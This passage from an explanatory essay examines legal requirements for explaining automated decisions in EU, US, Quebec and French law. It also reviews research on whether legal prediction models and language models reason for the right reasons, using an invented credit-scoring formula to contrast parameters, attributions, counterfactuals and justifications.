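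Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined that risk for the European Trade Union Institute. They applied the proposed amendments to four workplace cases that workers or regulators had won, including those against Uber and Ola, and concluded that similar cases could become harder to win. Their conclusion is a prediction about how courts would read provisions that are not yet law, and the institute has an interest in the outcome. But the cases do show why requests of this kind matter, because the drivers used them to obtain information that became important to their claims.

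### How much other laws ask for

*Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul et al., 2020) sorts European rules into four levels by how much information about a model they require. The least demanding rules require the main features, meaning the inputs that mattered most. Others require all the features, the way the features combined in a particular decision, or the whole model. In these rules, "parameters" usually means inputs rather than the numbers inside a model. Public authorities must go further and state all the factual and legal grounds for an administrative decision, and a judge must also answer the parties' arguments.

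American credit law requires only a limited explanation, but nearly every lender must give one. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived at her address for too short a time.

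The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose that people who just passed the invented phone score averaged 20 points for address, 17 for job and 14 for contracts. The applicant scored 15, 10 and 15, so she falls furthest behind on her job. If the averages among all applicants were 24, 15 and 17, she would fall furthest behind on her address. The same application and score can therefore give a different main reason, depending on the comparison group.

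In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued a circular stating that lenders could not use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse for vague reasons. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. Such guidance sets out the Bureau's view of the law. Lenders must still give specific reasons because the Act and Regulation B require them to.

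Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required a business that makes a fully automated decision about a person to tell them so. The business must also let the person present their case to an employee who can review the decision. If the person asks, it must give them the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". The law doesn't define "reasons" or "factors", but it lists them separately, so a list of inputs alone is probably not enough. Both must have "led to" the decision, so even a good defence of the result that a lawyer wrote later might not qualify.

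Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from certain "high-risk" systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions in which a human has the final say, most of which fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But Article 86 does not mention the system's logic, so an employer might satisfy it by explaining that software ranked the applicants, that a manager interviewed the top ten, and what she looked for. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for CK.

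Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU then changed the timetable for high-risk systems. Parliament approved the change in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* gives 29 June as the date of adoption. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties on high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for others. The effect on Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, is less clear. The right depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, so an applicant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

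France requires the most detail from its public authorities. Under its code on relations between the public and the administration, a person can ask how an algorithm contributed to an individual decision about her. The authority must then tell her the extent and manner of that contribution, the data processed and their sources, the parameters and any weights as applied to her situation, and the operations the system carried out. This is close to the Vienna expert's list, and the last item comes closest to legally requiring an explanation of each step. However, the authority must explain all of this intelligibly, and it can withhold secrets that the law protects.

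In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council set further conditions when the country allowed authorities to take more decisions by algorithm alone. An authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. It therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. It also may not decide by an algorithm alone if disclosing how that algorithm works would reveal certain protected secrets.

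The 2018 decision does not ban all machine learning, though people sometimes read it that way, because a model that developers train once and then leave unchanged does not revise its own rules. The duty to explain in detail may be a bigger obstacle for such a model, because an authority can approve every update to a neural network and still be unable to explain how the network treated one person.

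Bibal and colleagues' levels make these laws easier to compare. The table's right-hand column extends their scheme to rules they did not classify, and some of those rules fit it only loosely.

| What someone must disclose | Examples in Bibal and colleagues | Comparable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main features | EU rules on online rankings ("main parameters" and their relative importance) | US credit refusals; Quebec's "principal factors and parameters" |
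| All features | GDPR guidelines ("criteria relied on"); Belgian insurance law | *Dun & Bradstreet* on which data the system used; the data in the French list |
| How the features combined | GDPR guidelines ("rationale behind" the decision) | *Dun & Bradstreet* on procedure and principles; the French weights and operations |
| Whole model | EU rules on algorithmic trading | Material that a company may have to show a court under *Dun & Bradstreet* |
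| Facts and legal grounds | Duties of public administrations | Perhaps the "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 |
| Answers to the parties' arguments | Duties of judges | None of the laws on automated decisions discussed here |

The GDPR guidelines appear at two levels because they require either the rationale behind a decision or the criteria it relied on, and these take different amounts of work to provide. The scheme also leaves out who receives the information. The trading rules are at the highest of the four levels for models, but the firm gives the information to a financial regulator, and an investor who lost money could not use the rules to request the model. Counterfactual statements have no obvious place in the scheme either, because one may mention a single feature and still give the applicant some information about how the features combine.

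Bibal and colleagues argue that only interpretable models can satisfy a rule that requires providing the whole model, since receiving an opaque one would not help anyone understand it. They consider the duties of administrations and judges even harder to meet, because learned models do not work directly with legal grounds and arguments. Even a complete list of weighted inputs would not show which legal provision allowed an authority to refuse a benefit.

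### Cases decided on due process

When no statute on automated decisions settles what a public body must disclose, American courts ask whether the procedure was fair under the constitutional guarantee of due process. They reached different results in two well-known cases about secret scores.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores put him at high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the program's accuracy because the developer would not reveal how it weighed its inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and records that had gone into the program and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

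The court did require future reports to carry written warnings, including one that the developer's secrecy claim prevents disclosure of how the program weighs its factors. A warning like this advises judges to be careful but gives them no information to help them do so. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself did not understand the program well enough. Nobody had shown the judges the withheld information and asked them to weigh it, as the Court of Justice now requires in Europe.

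Teachers in Houston, Texas, had more success in a 2017 court case. Their school district rated them with software that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those with low scores. The company that owned the software kept its source code and other details secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available. A federal judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but let their procedural due process claim go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

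The two courts dealt with different uses of a score. The Wisconsin judge was free to disregard it, whereas in Houston a teacher could lose her job because of the score itself. The Houston judge was also concerned with whether anyone could check the calculation. A plain-language summary would not have helped with that, because the teachers' expert needed the formula and the data. The judge did not think the company had to reveal its secrets, since a court could protect the teachers by stopping the district from using the scores in this way. In the settlement that ended the case, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that the teachers could not verify.

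## Why do people who build and use language systems ask for the steps?

The teachers in Houston wanted the formula and the data behind their scores. Developers of a learned system already have both, but many of them still ask for an explanation. They worry that the system is right for the wrong reasons, relying on something that merely tends to accompany the correct answers in the data, and that it will make mistakes when that pattern no longer holds. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of held-back cases that it classifies correctly. A model that relies on an accidental pattern can still score well, because the held-back cases normally come from the same source as the training cases and are likely to contain the same pattern.

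A lawyer who uses such a program also has to check its answer before relying on it, because a client can sue her for negligent advice (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024, *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*). Even if the program is right in nine cases out of ten, she does not know whether it is right about her client's case.

### A benefit with six conditions

An early experiment by Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, shows how badly accuracy can mislead. He invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. To receive it, a claimant must:

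- be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man);
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
- be married to the patient;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or farther away if the patient is an out-patient.

With a real benefit, he could not have been sure what a network should learn. These conditions are more precise than many legal terms, but he got broadly the same results when he made them vaguer.

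A computer program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them describing claimants who met every condition. Each case contained the 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant numbers. Bench-Capon trained three neural networks, with one, two and three layers of calculation between input and output, and tested them on 2,000 new cases from the same program. The networks classified 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of these correctly.

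He then took claimants who met all the other conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks approved them at almost any age, so a child could have received a pensioner's benefit. The network with three layers did take age into account, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. All three networks ignored the condition about distance.

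The test had not exposed this because most of the ineligible claimants failed several conditions. The program that generated them chose one condition for each to fail and filled in the other facts at random. Suppose a network checks only four of the six conditions. Out of 1,200 ineligible claimants, the program made 800 fail one of those four, and the network rejects them all. The other 400 were made to fail one of the two unchecked conditions, but each checked condition also rules out about half of those who remain, so only about 25 are wrongly accepted. With 1,200 eligible claimants added, that is about 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of almost 99 per cent.

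Bench-Capon next tested the networks on ineligible claimants who each failed only one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. When he also trained new networks on such cases, two of the three reached about 98 per cent on this harder test. They still set the pension age 15 years too low, but they got the five-year difference between men and women right.

The one-layer network scored 99.25 per cent on the original test both before and after this retraining, so the score did not show that it now applied the rules much better. Bench-Capon could build the better training set only because he already knew the conditions, unlike someone who hopes to discover them from past cases. He thought real claims might resemble the better set, since people seldom claim a benefit they have no chance of getting, but he did not want to rely on that.

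### More data and real law

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. They added training sets of 50,000 cases and ran each version 50 times. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of the network with one layer between input and output. In the age test, claimants meet every condition except possibly the one about age, and the distance test works the same way.

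| Ineligible training cases | Training cases | Original test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail one or more conditions | 2,400 | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| Fail exactly one | 2,400 | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Fail one or more conditions | 50,000 | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| Fail exactly one | 50,000 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Half the claimants in the distance test are eligible, so a network that approved everyone would score 50 per cent. The network in the first row does no better. But a developer who compared the first two rows only on the original test would choose it, because it scores 99.0 per cent there and the second row scores 96.1. Training it on twenty times as much data of the same kind raised its original test score to 99.8 per cent, but it still got about four in ten of the age cases wrong.

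Steging and colleagues also tested networks on real law, writing the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage as a formula with ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases classified roughly 96 per cent or more of all possible cases correctly. The rules require the harmful act to be imputable to the person, for instance because he was at fault. When only this condition failed, the three-layer network still classified him as liable 87.5 per cent of the time. Imputability alone decides the outcome in only 16 of the 1,024 cases, and a training set of 500 would contain about four of them.

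Steging and colleagues recommend a separate test for each condition, much as programmers test each part of their software. These tests work for any kind of model and don't require looking inside it, but someone has to be able to state the conditions.

### Predicting what a court will decide

Nobody has a complete list of the conditions on which a real court decides, which complicates legal outcome prediction, the task of predicting a court's ruling from the text of a case. People wrote the legal reasoning in early programs by hand, often as analogies with past cases and differences from them. Valvoda and colleagues explain that people also had to prepare each case and update the rules as the law changed, which hindered the programs' use. Researchers now mostly train language models on past cases. Since they cannot test these models condition by condition, they compare the grounds a model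 uses with those a lawyer would use.

*ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) used about 35,000 judgments of the Supreme Court of India to test whether a model could predict if the court accepted or rejected an appeal, and pick out the sentences that led to its prediction. The best model was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for legal experts. The sentences the model picked also differed significantly from the experts' explanations. Those explanations cover only 56 cases, according to *Vichara* (2026), whereas a later Indian dataset, PredEx, has expert explanations for all 3,044 cases in its test set.

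The models in this work take parts of the judgment itself as input, and *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) notes that the end of the document can help them predict the outcome. A judge already knows her decision when she writes those pages, so a model may be relying on her wording instead of the merits of the appeal. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) tries to avoid this by giving models only the facts, statutes, precedents and similar material from each judgment.

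Errors in the data can mislead researchers too. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights, and it rejects many of them as inadmissible without deciding whether there was a violation. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked a widely used dataset from 2019. The court had actually found no violation in only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation". Most of the others were inadmissible. A model could therefore have scored well by learning to recognise inadmissible complaints.

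Valvoda and Cotterell instead compared how models and judges use past cases. They argue that lawyers have a theory of how past cases should affect an outcome, but no accepted theory of how single words do. The only past cases available to a model are those in its training data. A researcher could measure the influence of one such case by removing it, retraining the model and checking how the prediction for a new case changes. Repeating this for more than 8,000 training cases would take far too long, so Valvoda and Cotterell used a mathematical approximation of the effect of giving one training case slightly more weight.

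They then compared the cases that influenced the model with those the judge cited or that concerned the same legal claims. The highest correlation between the two rankings was 0.18, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was clearest for past cases with the same outcome as the new one. For most other kinds of precedent, including cases a judge cites to explain why the new case is different, it was negligible or negative. Models that predicted outcomes better were no closer to judges in how they used precedent. Citations are an imperfect standard, since a judge does not list every case that influenced her, but that seems unlikely to explain such a weak correlation.

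Scores have risen since then, though researchers do not all use the same measure. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) reports an F1 score, which counts both missed and false predictions, of about 90 per cent for one recent Indian model. It also reports that none of the Indian systems it reviews checks whether its reasoning rests on real precedents.

### Highlighted text

Many researchers in language processing have accepted a highlighted passage, which they call a rationale, as an explanation. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) collected 11,000 Strasbourg cases in which the facts appear as numbered paragraphs. Their model predicted which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant had accused the state of violating, rather than the court's ruling, which is harder to infer from the facts. A paragraph about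 a beating by the police suggests the article on torture, while one about the applicant's birthplace rarely helps with the prediction.

The model mixes information from all the paragraphs, then selects some and blanks out the rest before it makes its prediction. The numbers that represent a selected paragraph may therefore carry information from a blanked one, so the selection doesn't guarantee that the model used only the selected paragraphs.

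Chalkidis and colleagues judged the model's selections against the paragraphs that the court referred to in its reasoning and, for 50 cases, against those that a legal expert marked as relevant. Rewarding the model for choosing neighbouring paragraphs did not help, although the same idea had helped researchers who highlighted single words. The team concluded that the task was very challenging.

When researchers have no expert's markings, they can still test whether a rationale matters to the model. They compare the model's confidence in its prediction on the full text, on the highlighted text alone, and on everything else:

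*sufficiency* = 1 − (confidence on full text − confidence on highlighted text)

*comprehensiveness* = confidence on full text − confidence on the rest

Negative differences count as zero. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident of a violation when it reads the whole case, 85 per cent when it reads only the highlighted passages, and 40 per cent when it reads only the rest. Sufficiency is then 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.50. Higher scores are better for both.

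Namazov and colleagues tested two highlighting methods this way, using rescaled scores and a model that predicted violations with an F1 score of 77 per cent. The better method scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for passages chosen at random. They then asked a legal expert whether the highlights from ten cases supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The better method failed on both counts in seven cases, and the other method in nine. Many highlights were fragments, such as "sold the" or a date without an event. A second expert, working from the facts alone, had marked whole paragraphs or long parts of them, but selected less text overall than the better method.

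If these highlights are faithful, the model was predicting violations from fragments with no legal meaning. It would then have been right for the wrong reasons, and nobody would have noticed from the scores. But another test of faithfulness ranked the two methods differently, so we can't be certain the model relied on those fragments. The study also used an older and much smaller kind of model than today's chatbots.

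Even a perfect highlight leaves out the inference. It may show that a paragraph about eighteen months in detention mattered, but not whether the model treated the detention as too long, as lacking a legal basis, or as a sign of something else. The choice of passage is also partly a matter of opinion. One expert marked Chalkidis and colleagues' 50 cases, and one expert did all the final ratings for Namazov and colleagues, so we can't learn from either set of judgments how often two lawyers would agree. The team that wrote the rating instructions for the later study needed several rounds of discussion over twelve trial cases to agree on what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion.

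### Reasons in sentences

Language models can also write out their reasons, stating a rule, applying it to the facts and dealing with an objection. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts rated explanations that models wrote for their choice of Indian statutes, and gave GPT-4's explanations an average of 3.91 out of 4. They rated how well each explanation fitted the statutes the model had named, not whether it was faithful to how the model chose them.

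In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression and asked for an assessment and a prediction. The court normally takes four steps in such cases, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's answers with the court's reasoning in 22 cases.

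The model nearly always went through the four steps, even when the instructions did not mention them. Its predictions were right in 17 or 18 of the 22 cases, depending on the instructions, but predicting a violation every time would have been right in 17. Instructions written by a legal expert raised the students' average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the predictions did not improve.

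In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld printouts and photocopies from a prisoner. The model wrote that the evidence "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". That finding would have settled the case for the prisoner, but the model went on to the next steps as if the case were still open. It relied on a lower Turkish court's decision that a higher court had overturned. It also missed a practical point that persuaded the Strasbourg court: staff cannot be expected to search piles of photocopies for hidden messages, whereas published books pose less of a problem.

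Raina and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning is almost unrelated to whether the prediction is right. The correlation was 0.08, and the average thoroughness rating was 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for incorrect ones. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because there were only a few wrong predictions and the students' ratings were not very consistent.

The three students agreed on whether a step was present in 97 per cent of the answers they checked, and their ratings for thoroughness were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. But nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5, so they would often have been that close by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the thoroughness ratings scored only 0.09. The researchers attribute this low score to the ratings being nearly all high, which is a fair defence of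 the students. Still, ratings that distinguish so weakly between good and bad answers could hardly correlate strongly with anything.

Other language models were not a good substitute for the student raters. Three models rated the same answers, and their ratings agreed with one another more than the students' did (0.41 on that scale) but correlated only weakly with the students' average.

### Trees of inferences

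A tree breaks an explanation into inferences that a reader can check one at a time. The conclusion is at the top, the statements that support it are underneath, and each of those rests on further statements until the tree reaches facts in the text. In Bench-Capon's example, the conclusion might be that Anna is entitled to the benefit. One branch would show that she is of pensionable age, because she is a woman, she is 63, and women reach pensionable age at 60. Five other branches would cover the other conditions. A reader who disagrees can point to the exact place where the argument fails, as the defence could with Alexy's table.

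*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) uses similar trees as marking schemes. It covers Korean judgments and tests the reasoning, or chain of thought, that a language model writes before its answer. The trees set out the legal issues, so a marker can check whether the model found and analysed them. With a tree to follow, another language model could reportedly mark the reasoning about as reliably as licensed lawyers. The model judges in Raina and colleagues' study did worse, perhaps because rating thoroughness from 1 to 5 is harder than checking for specific issues. Even the strongest models tested with the trees could not fully handle complex cases.

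A correct tree still does not show how the system reached its answer. Bench-Capon's faulty networks would also have approved Anna if she met the other conditions, because they approved people of nearly any age. Someone could attach her tree to the networks' output, and every inference in it would be sound.

### Does understanding imply being able to explain?

Some people ask for explanations because of what developers claim about their systems. By 2023, the leading systems had outscored people on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tests. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) doubted that this amounted to superhuman understanding. On most of the tasks, researchers had tested people on only a small sample of the questions, sometimes as little as 3 per cent. Systems could also answer correctly without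 real evidence by using accidental correlations between training and test questions. Because developers were competing for high scores, they had little incentive to build systems that explain their answers.

A claim of human-level understanding arguably implies more than a high score. Someone who has understood a contract can usually say why it forbids subletting and point to the clause. If a developer claims that a system understands the contract as well as a person does, it is reasonable to expect the system to do this too. This standard is stricter than a benchmark, but it applies only to developers who claim understanding, not to a company that sells a program merely as a good predictor of court rulings.

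A good-looking explanation does not prove that a system has understood anything. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes giving three language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a judgment. The examiners noted that the most advanced models, particularly GPT-4.1, produced documents that could seem professionally drafted to a non-expert. GPT-4.1 got the highest mark for its judgment, 37 out of 100, and all three models failed.

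## How does a reason a person accepts differ from a list of parameters?

The language models that failed the Polish exam are far too large for anyone to check an explanation against the calculation behind it. An invented credit model with three inputs is small enough for a reader to redo every sum, so if an explanation of it leaves something out, the model's complexity is not the reason.

### One refusal described in numbers

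A lender trains a model on its past loans and gets this formula:

*score* = −1.0 + 0.8 × *income* − 1.5 × *missed payments* − 0.9 × *D*

Income is in thousands of euros a month, and *D* is 1 for people who live in district D and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has missed one payment and lives in D. Her score is −1.0 + 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.9 = −1.8, so the lender refuses her.

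The lender could send her the parameters. She could repeat the calculation if she knew to enter her income in thousands of euros, as 2 and not 2,000. But she could not judge how much an input matters from the size of its parameter, because that size depends on the unit. If the lender recorded income in single euros, the income parameter would change from 0.8 to 0.0008 and every decision would stay the same.

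The lender could instead compare her with its average applicant, who earns 2,500 euros and has missed 0.4 payments. One applicant in five lives in D, so the average value of *D* is 0.2, and the average score is 0.22.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Parameter × difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 × −0.5 | −0.40 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −1.5 × 0.6 | −0.90 |
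| Lives in D | 1 | 0.2 | −0.9 × 0.8 | −0.72 |

The contributions add up to −2.02, which is the drop from 0.22 to −1.8. A list like this, which scores each input's share in one result, is a feature attribution. The missed payment comes first, the district second and income last. A different comparison group would change the list, as it would change the reasons in American refusal letters. If she were compared with the average resident of D, her address would contribute nothing.

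Or the lender could tell her what would have changed the result. With an income of 4,250 euros she would have scored exactly 0 and got the loan. Without the missed payment she would have scored −0.3, and with an address in another district −0.9, so neither change alone would have been enough. Both together would have brought her to 0.6.

All these statements are true, but income plays a different part in each. In the formula it adds 1.6 points, so it counts in her favour. In the comparison with the average applicant it counts slightly against her. In the last answer it is the only factor that would have got her the loan if changed on its own.

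The choice is harder still for someone who only just fails. If she earned 4,200 euros, her score would be −0.04, and 50 euros more, a clean record or a different address would each be enough to pass. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, take a similar case from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor. Taylor imagined a score with eight inputs. An applicant one point short might find each of them listed as a "principal reason", the phrase American credit law uses. The list would be correct in one sense, since a gain on any input would change the result, but it would hardly be the specific notice that the law is meant to secure.

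The answer about income also hides the district. "We would have accepted you if you had earned 4,250 euros a month" gives no hint that her address counted. The lender could add, just as truthfully, "We would have refused you wherever you lived." Yet the same formula, rearranged to show the lowest monthly income it accepts, looks like this:

| Missed payments | Living elsewhere | Living in D |
|---|---|---|
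| None | €1,250 | €2,375 |
| One | €3,125 | €4,250 |
| Two | €5,000 | €6,125 |

Everyone in district D has to earn 1,125 euros a month more than a person elsewhere with the same payment record. That sentence contains no parameters, and an applicant could understand it without mathematics. It is probably the most useful description of the model that the lender could give her. But she could not learn from it why the lender treats her district this way or whether that is legal.

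### What the lender would have to add

Suppose she writes back to ask why her district counts, and the lender truthfully answers that borrowers in D have repaid less often than borrowers elsewhere with similar incomes and payment records. The lender has now given a reason in favour of its rule, which it did not do in any of its earlier answers.

Schauer argued that a reason covers more than one case, but so does the formula. It applies the −0.9 to every resident of D, more consistently than any judge would. The difference is that the lender has not committed itself to −0.9, so it can retrain the model next month and get −0.4 without breaking a commitment. Once it says that the district counts because it helps to predict repayment, it is committed to what that reason implies. Gender and mother tongue were also associated with bad credit records in the Finnish scoring system, so the same reason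 would justify using them. A lender that does not want to defend those inputs needs a narrower reason for using the district.

It also has to connect the district with the purpose of the assessment, which is to find out whether this applicant will repay. That connection is obvious to most people for income, which repayments come out of, and for missed payments, but not for an address. Suppose that 12 in every 100 comparable borrowers in D default, against 6 in 100 elsewhere. The lender then has good statistical grounds for expecting more losses in D, but 88 of those 100 borrowers pay what they owe. The Finnish tribunal objected to the use of place of residence because of this gap between the group and the individual. The lender might even have caused the pattern itself. If it used to send its payment reminders to D late, more people there would have missed payments, and a model trained on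 those records would count living in D against applicants because of the lender's mistake.

The lender's use of the district must also be lawful. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, as quoted in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about "income and expenses and other financial and economic circumstances". The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Income and missed payments easily fit this description. To use the district, the lender would have to argue that where a person lives is one of her economic circumstances and that a loan of this size requires knowing it.

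The district may also be a proxy for something the law protects, such as ethnic origin. Selbst and Barocas observe that an American lender can knowingly rely on such a proxy and honestly cite it in its refusal letter. Like the Finnish applicant, the person refused could not detect this from her own result alone. The number −0.9 doesn't show whether the district is a proxy or whether using it is lawful. If a government banned the use of addresses, the parameter would keep its value and predict defaults as well as before, though using it would be illegal.

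Finally, a reason gives the applicant something to argue with. If she has only the formula, she can object that she never missed a payment or that the lender added up wrongly. A statistician could question how the lender arrived at −0.9, but she has no obvious way to challenge that figure. If she has the reason, she can answer that she moved to D last month, that the figures are ten years old, or that her neighbours' debts are not hers.

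Selbst and Barocas note that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who advocate counterfactual explanations, concede that a person who wants to contest a decision will probably also need to understand its logic. Selbst and Barocas further object that an answer like "earn 4,250 euros" takes the lender's rules as given and helps people meet them, so it shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the people who designed the system to the people it affects. In this case, it would turn a dispute about the district into a problem with her salary.

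### Clear rules that still make no sense

Selbst and Barocas separate two complaints about learned models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but cannot think of a sensible story to account for them. The invented model is not inscrutable, because it has only three inputs and its score changes steadily with each one, always in the same direction.

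A rule can be easy to read and still be baffling. Taylor described a real American credit-scoring system from around 1980 that gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months. Their score dropped to 30 after six months and to 27 after a year and a half, and didn't return to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. A refused applicant could easily look up her points, but she would still wonder why a lender should trust her less after a year in the same flat than in the week she moved in.

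According to Zerilli in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI aims to help people judge whether an automated decision is justified. Selbst and Barocas argue that neither the technical methods nor the laws achieve this, because both describe how a model operates without explaining why it should operate that way. People are left to judge by intuition whether the description seems right.

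Looking at the associations a model has learned can sometimes reveal a problem. Researchers who had trained a model to predict complications from pneumonia found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors could see at once that something was wrong. Patients with asthma had done better in the hospital's records because they watched their breathing, came in earlier and received faster and more focused treatment. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have treated them as less urgent.

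But if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, a doctor would have had no ready explanation for why it should matter to pneumonia, and no good grounds for dismissing it either. People also accept intuitive explanations too easily. In a well-known experiment, a model for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas both remembered the finding while writing, but they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow until they looked it up. They suspect that the explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

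Some American scholars want the law to require an intuitive connection between a factor and the outcome it predicts. Pauline Kim discusses a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. She argues that an employer should not be allowed to rely on such a pattern if nobody can meaningfully explain it and its use disadvantages a protected group. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich argue similarly about a model that picks job applicants by their taste in music. Selbst and Barocas object that a pattern can be both strange and real, and that finding such patterns is much of the point of machine learning. Their objection is sound as far as prediction goes, but it is less clear that a loan applicant should be disadvantaged by a pattern that nobody, including the lender, understands.

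Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers write down why they built the model as they did. In their example, black applicants sue a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses them more often than others. The applicants' lawyer asks the lead engineer what the data have to do with creditworthiness, and she can only answer that "the data says so". Under the rule that Kim and the others favour, the lender would lose at that point. With proper records, the engineer might show that her team had tested the model with and without the data, and that using the data reduced the difference between the groups. Or the records might show that more intuitive inputs would have worked equally well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas claim only that a court should hear such an answer, not that it must win the case.

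The same inquiry applies to the district. The lender's files might show that its staff tried the model without addresses and found hardly any loss of accuracy, which would make the extra 1,125 euros very hard to defend. They might show what the lender was trying to predict, which matters because a firm that wants to avoid defaults may build a different model from a firm that wants to maximise profit. They would also show what the lender does with the score. Anyone could object, without looking at the formula, if a predatory firm used the same estimates of default to find people with few other options and charge them more than their risk warrants.

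An applicant is unlikely to see these files, though. The GDPR requires organisations to write an impact assessment for high-risk processing, but they may keep it private. Documentation therefore helps courts and regulators more than it helps a refused applicant.

### A good reason that leaves out the district

Górski wants the letter to contain the justification. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. He thinks technical explanations belong to the context of discovery, while a consumer needs the context of justification. The lender should set out the facts of her case and the relevant provisions of the law and the contract, and connect them in a chain of argument. Formulae, parameters or a bare statement that the lender used AI do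 not help her.

Górski compares the bank to a court that needs expert evidence. A Polish court may nearly always follow its expert, but it cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. A bank that buys a score from an outside agency should be in the same position. Górski also cites guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which organisations should explain why they consider the data they use pertinent. The invented lender might find it awkward to explain why it considers the district pertinent.

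Górski's reading of the law goes further than the case law so far. In CK's case, the Court of Justice did not require the company to defend the factors it used. Górski points out that the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. His argument is reasonable, but a lender could reply that "effects" means only what the processing did to the borrower's application.

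Górski also treats a justification as "actionable knowledge", but in this case justifying the decision and guiding the applicant are separate. The answer about 4,250 euros tells her what to do without justifying the decision. A good defence of counting missed payments would justify part of the decision, but she could not act on it, because she cannot undo the payment she missed.

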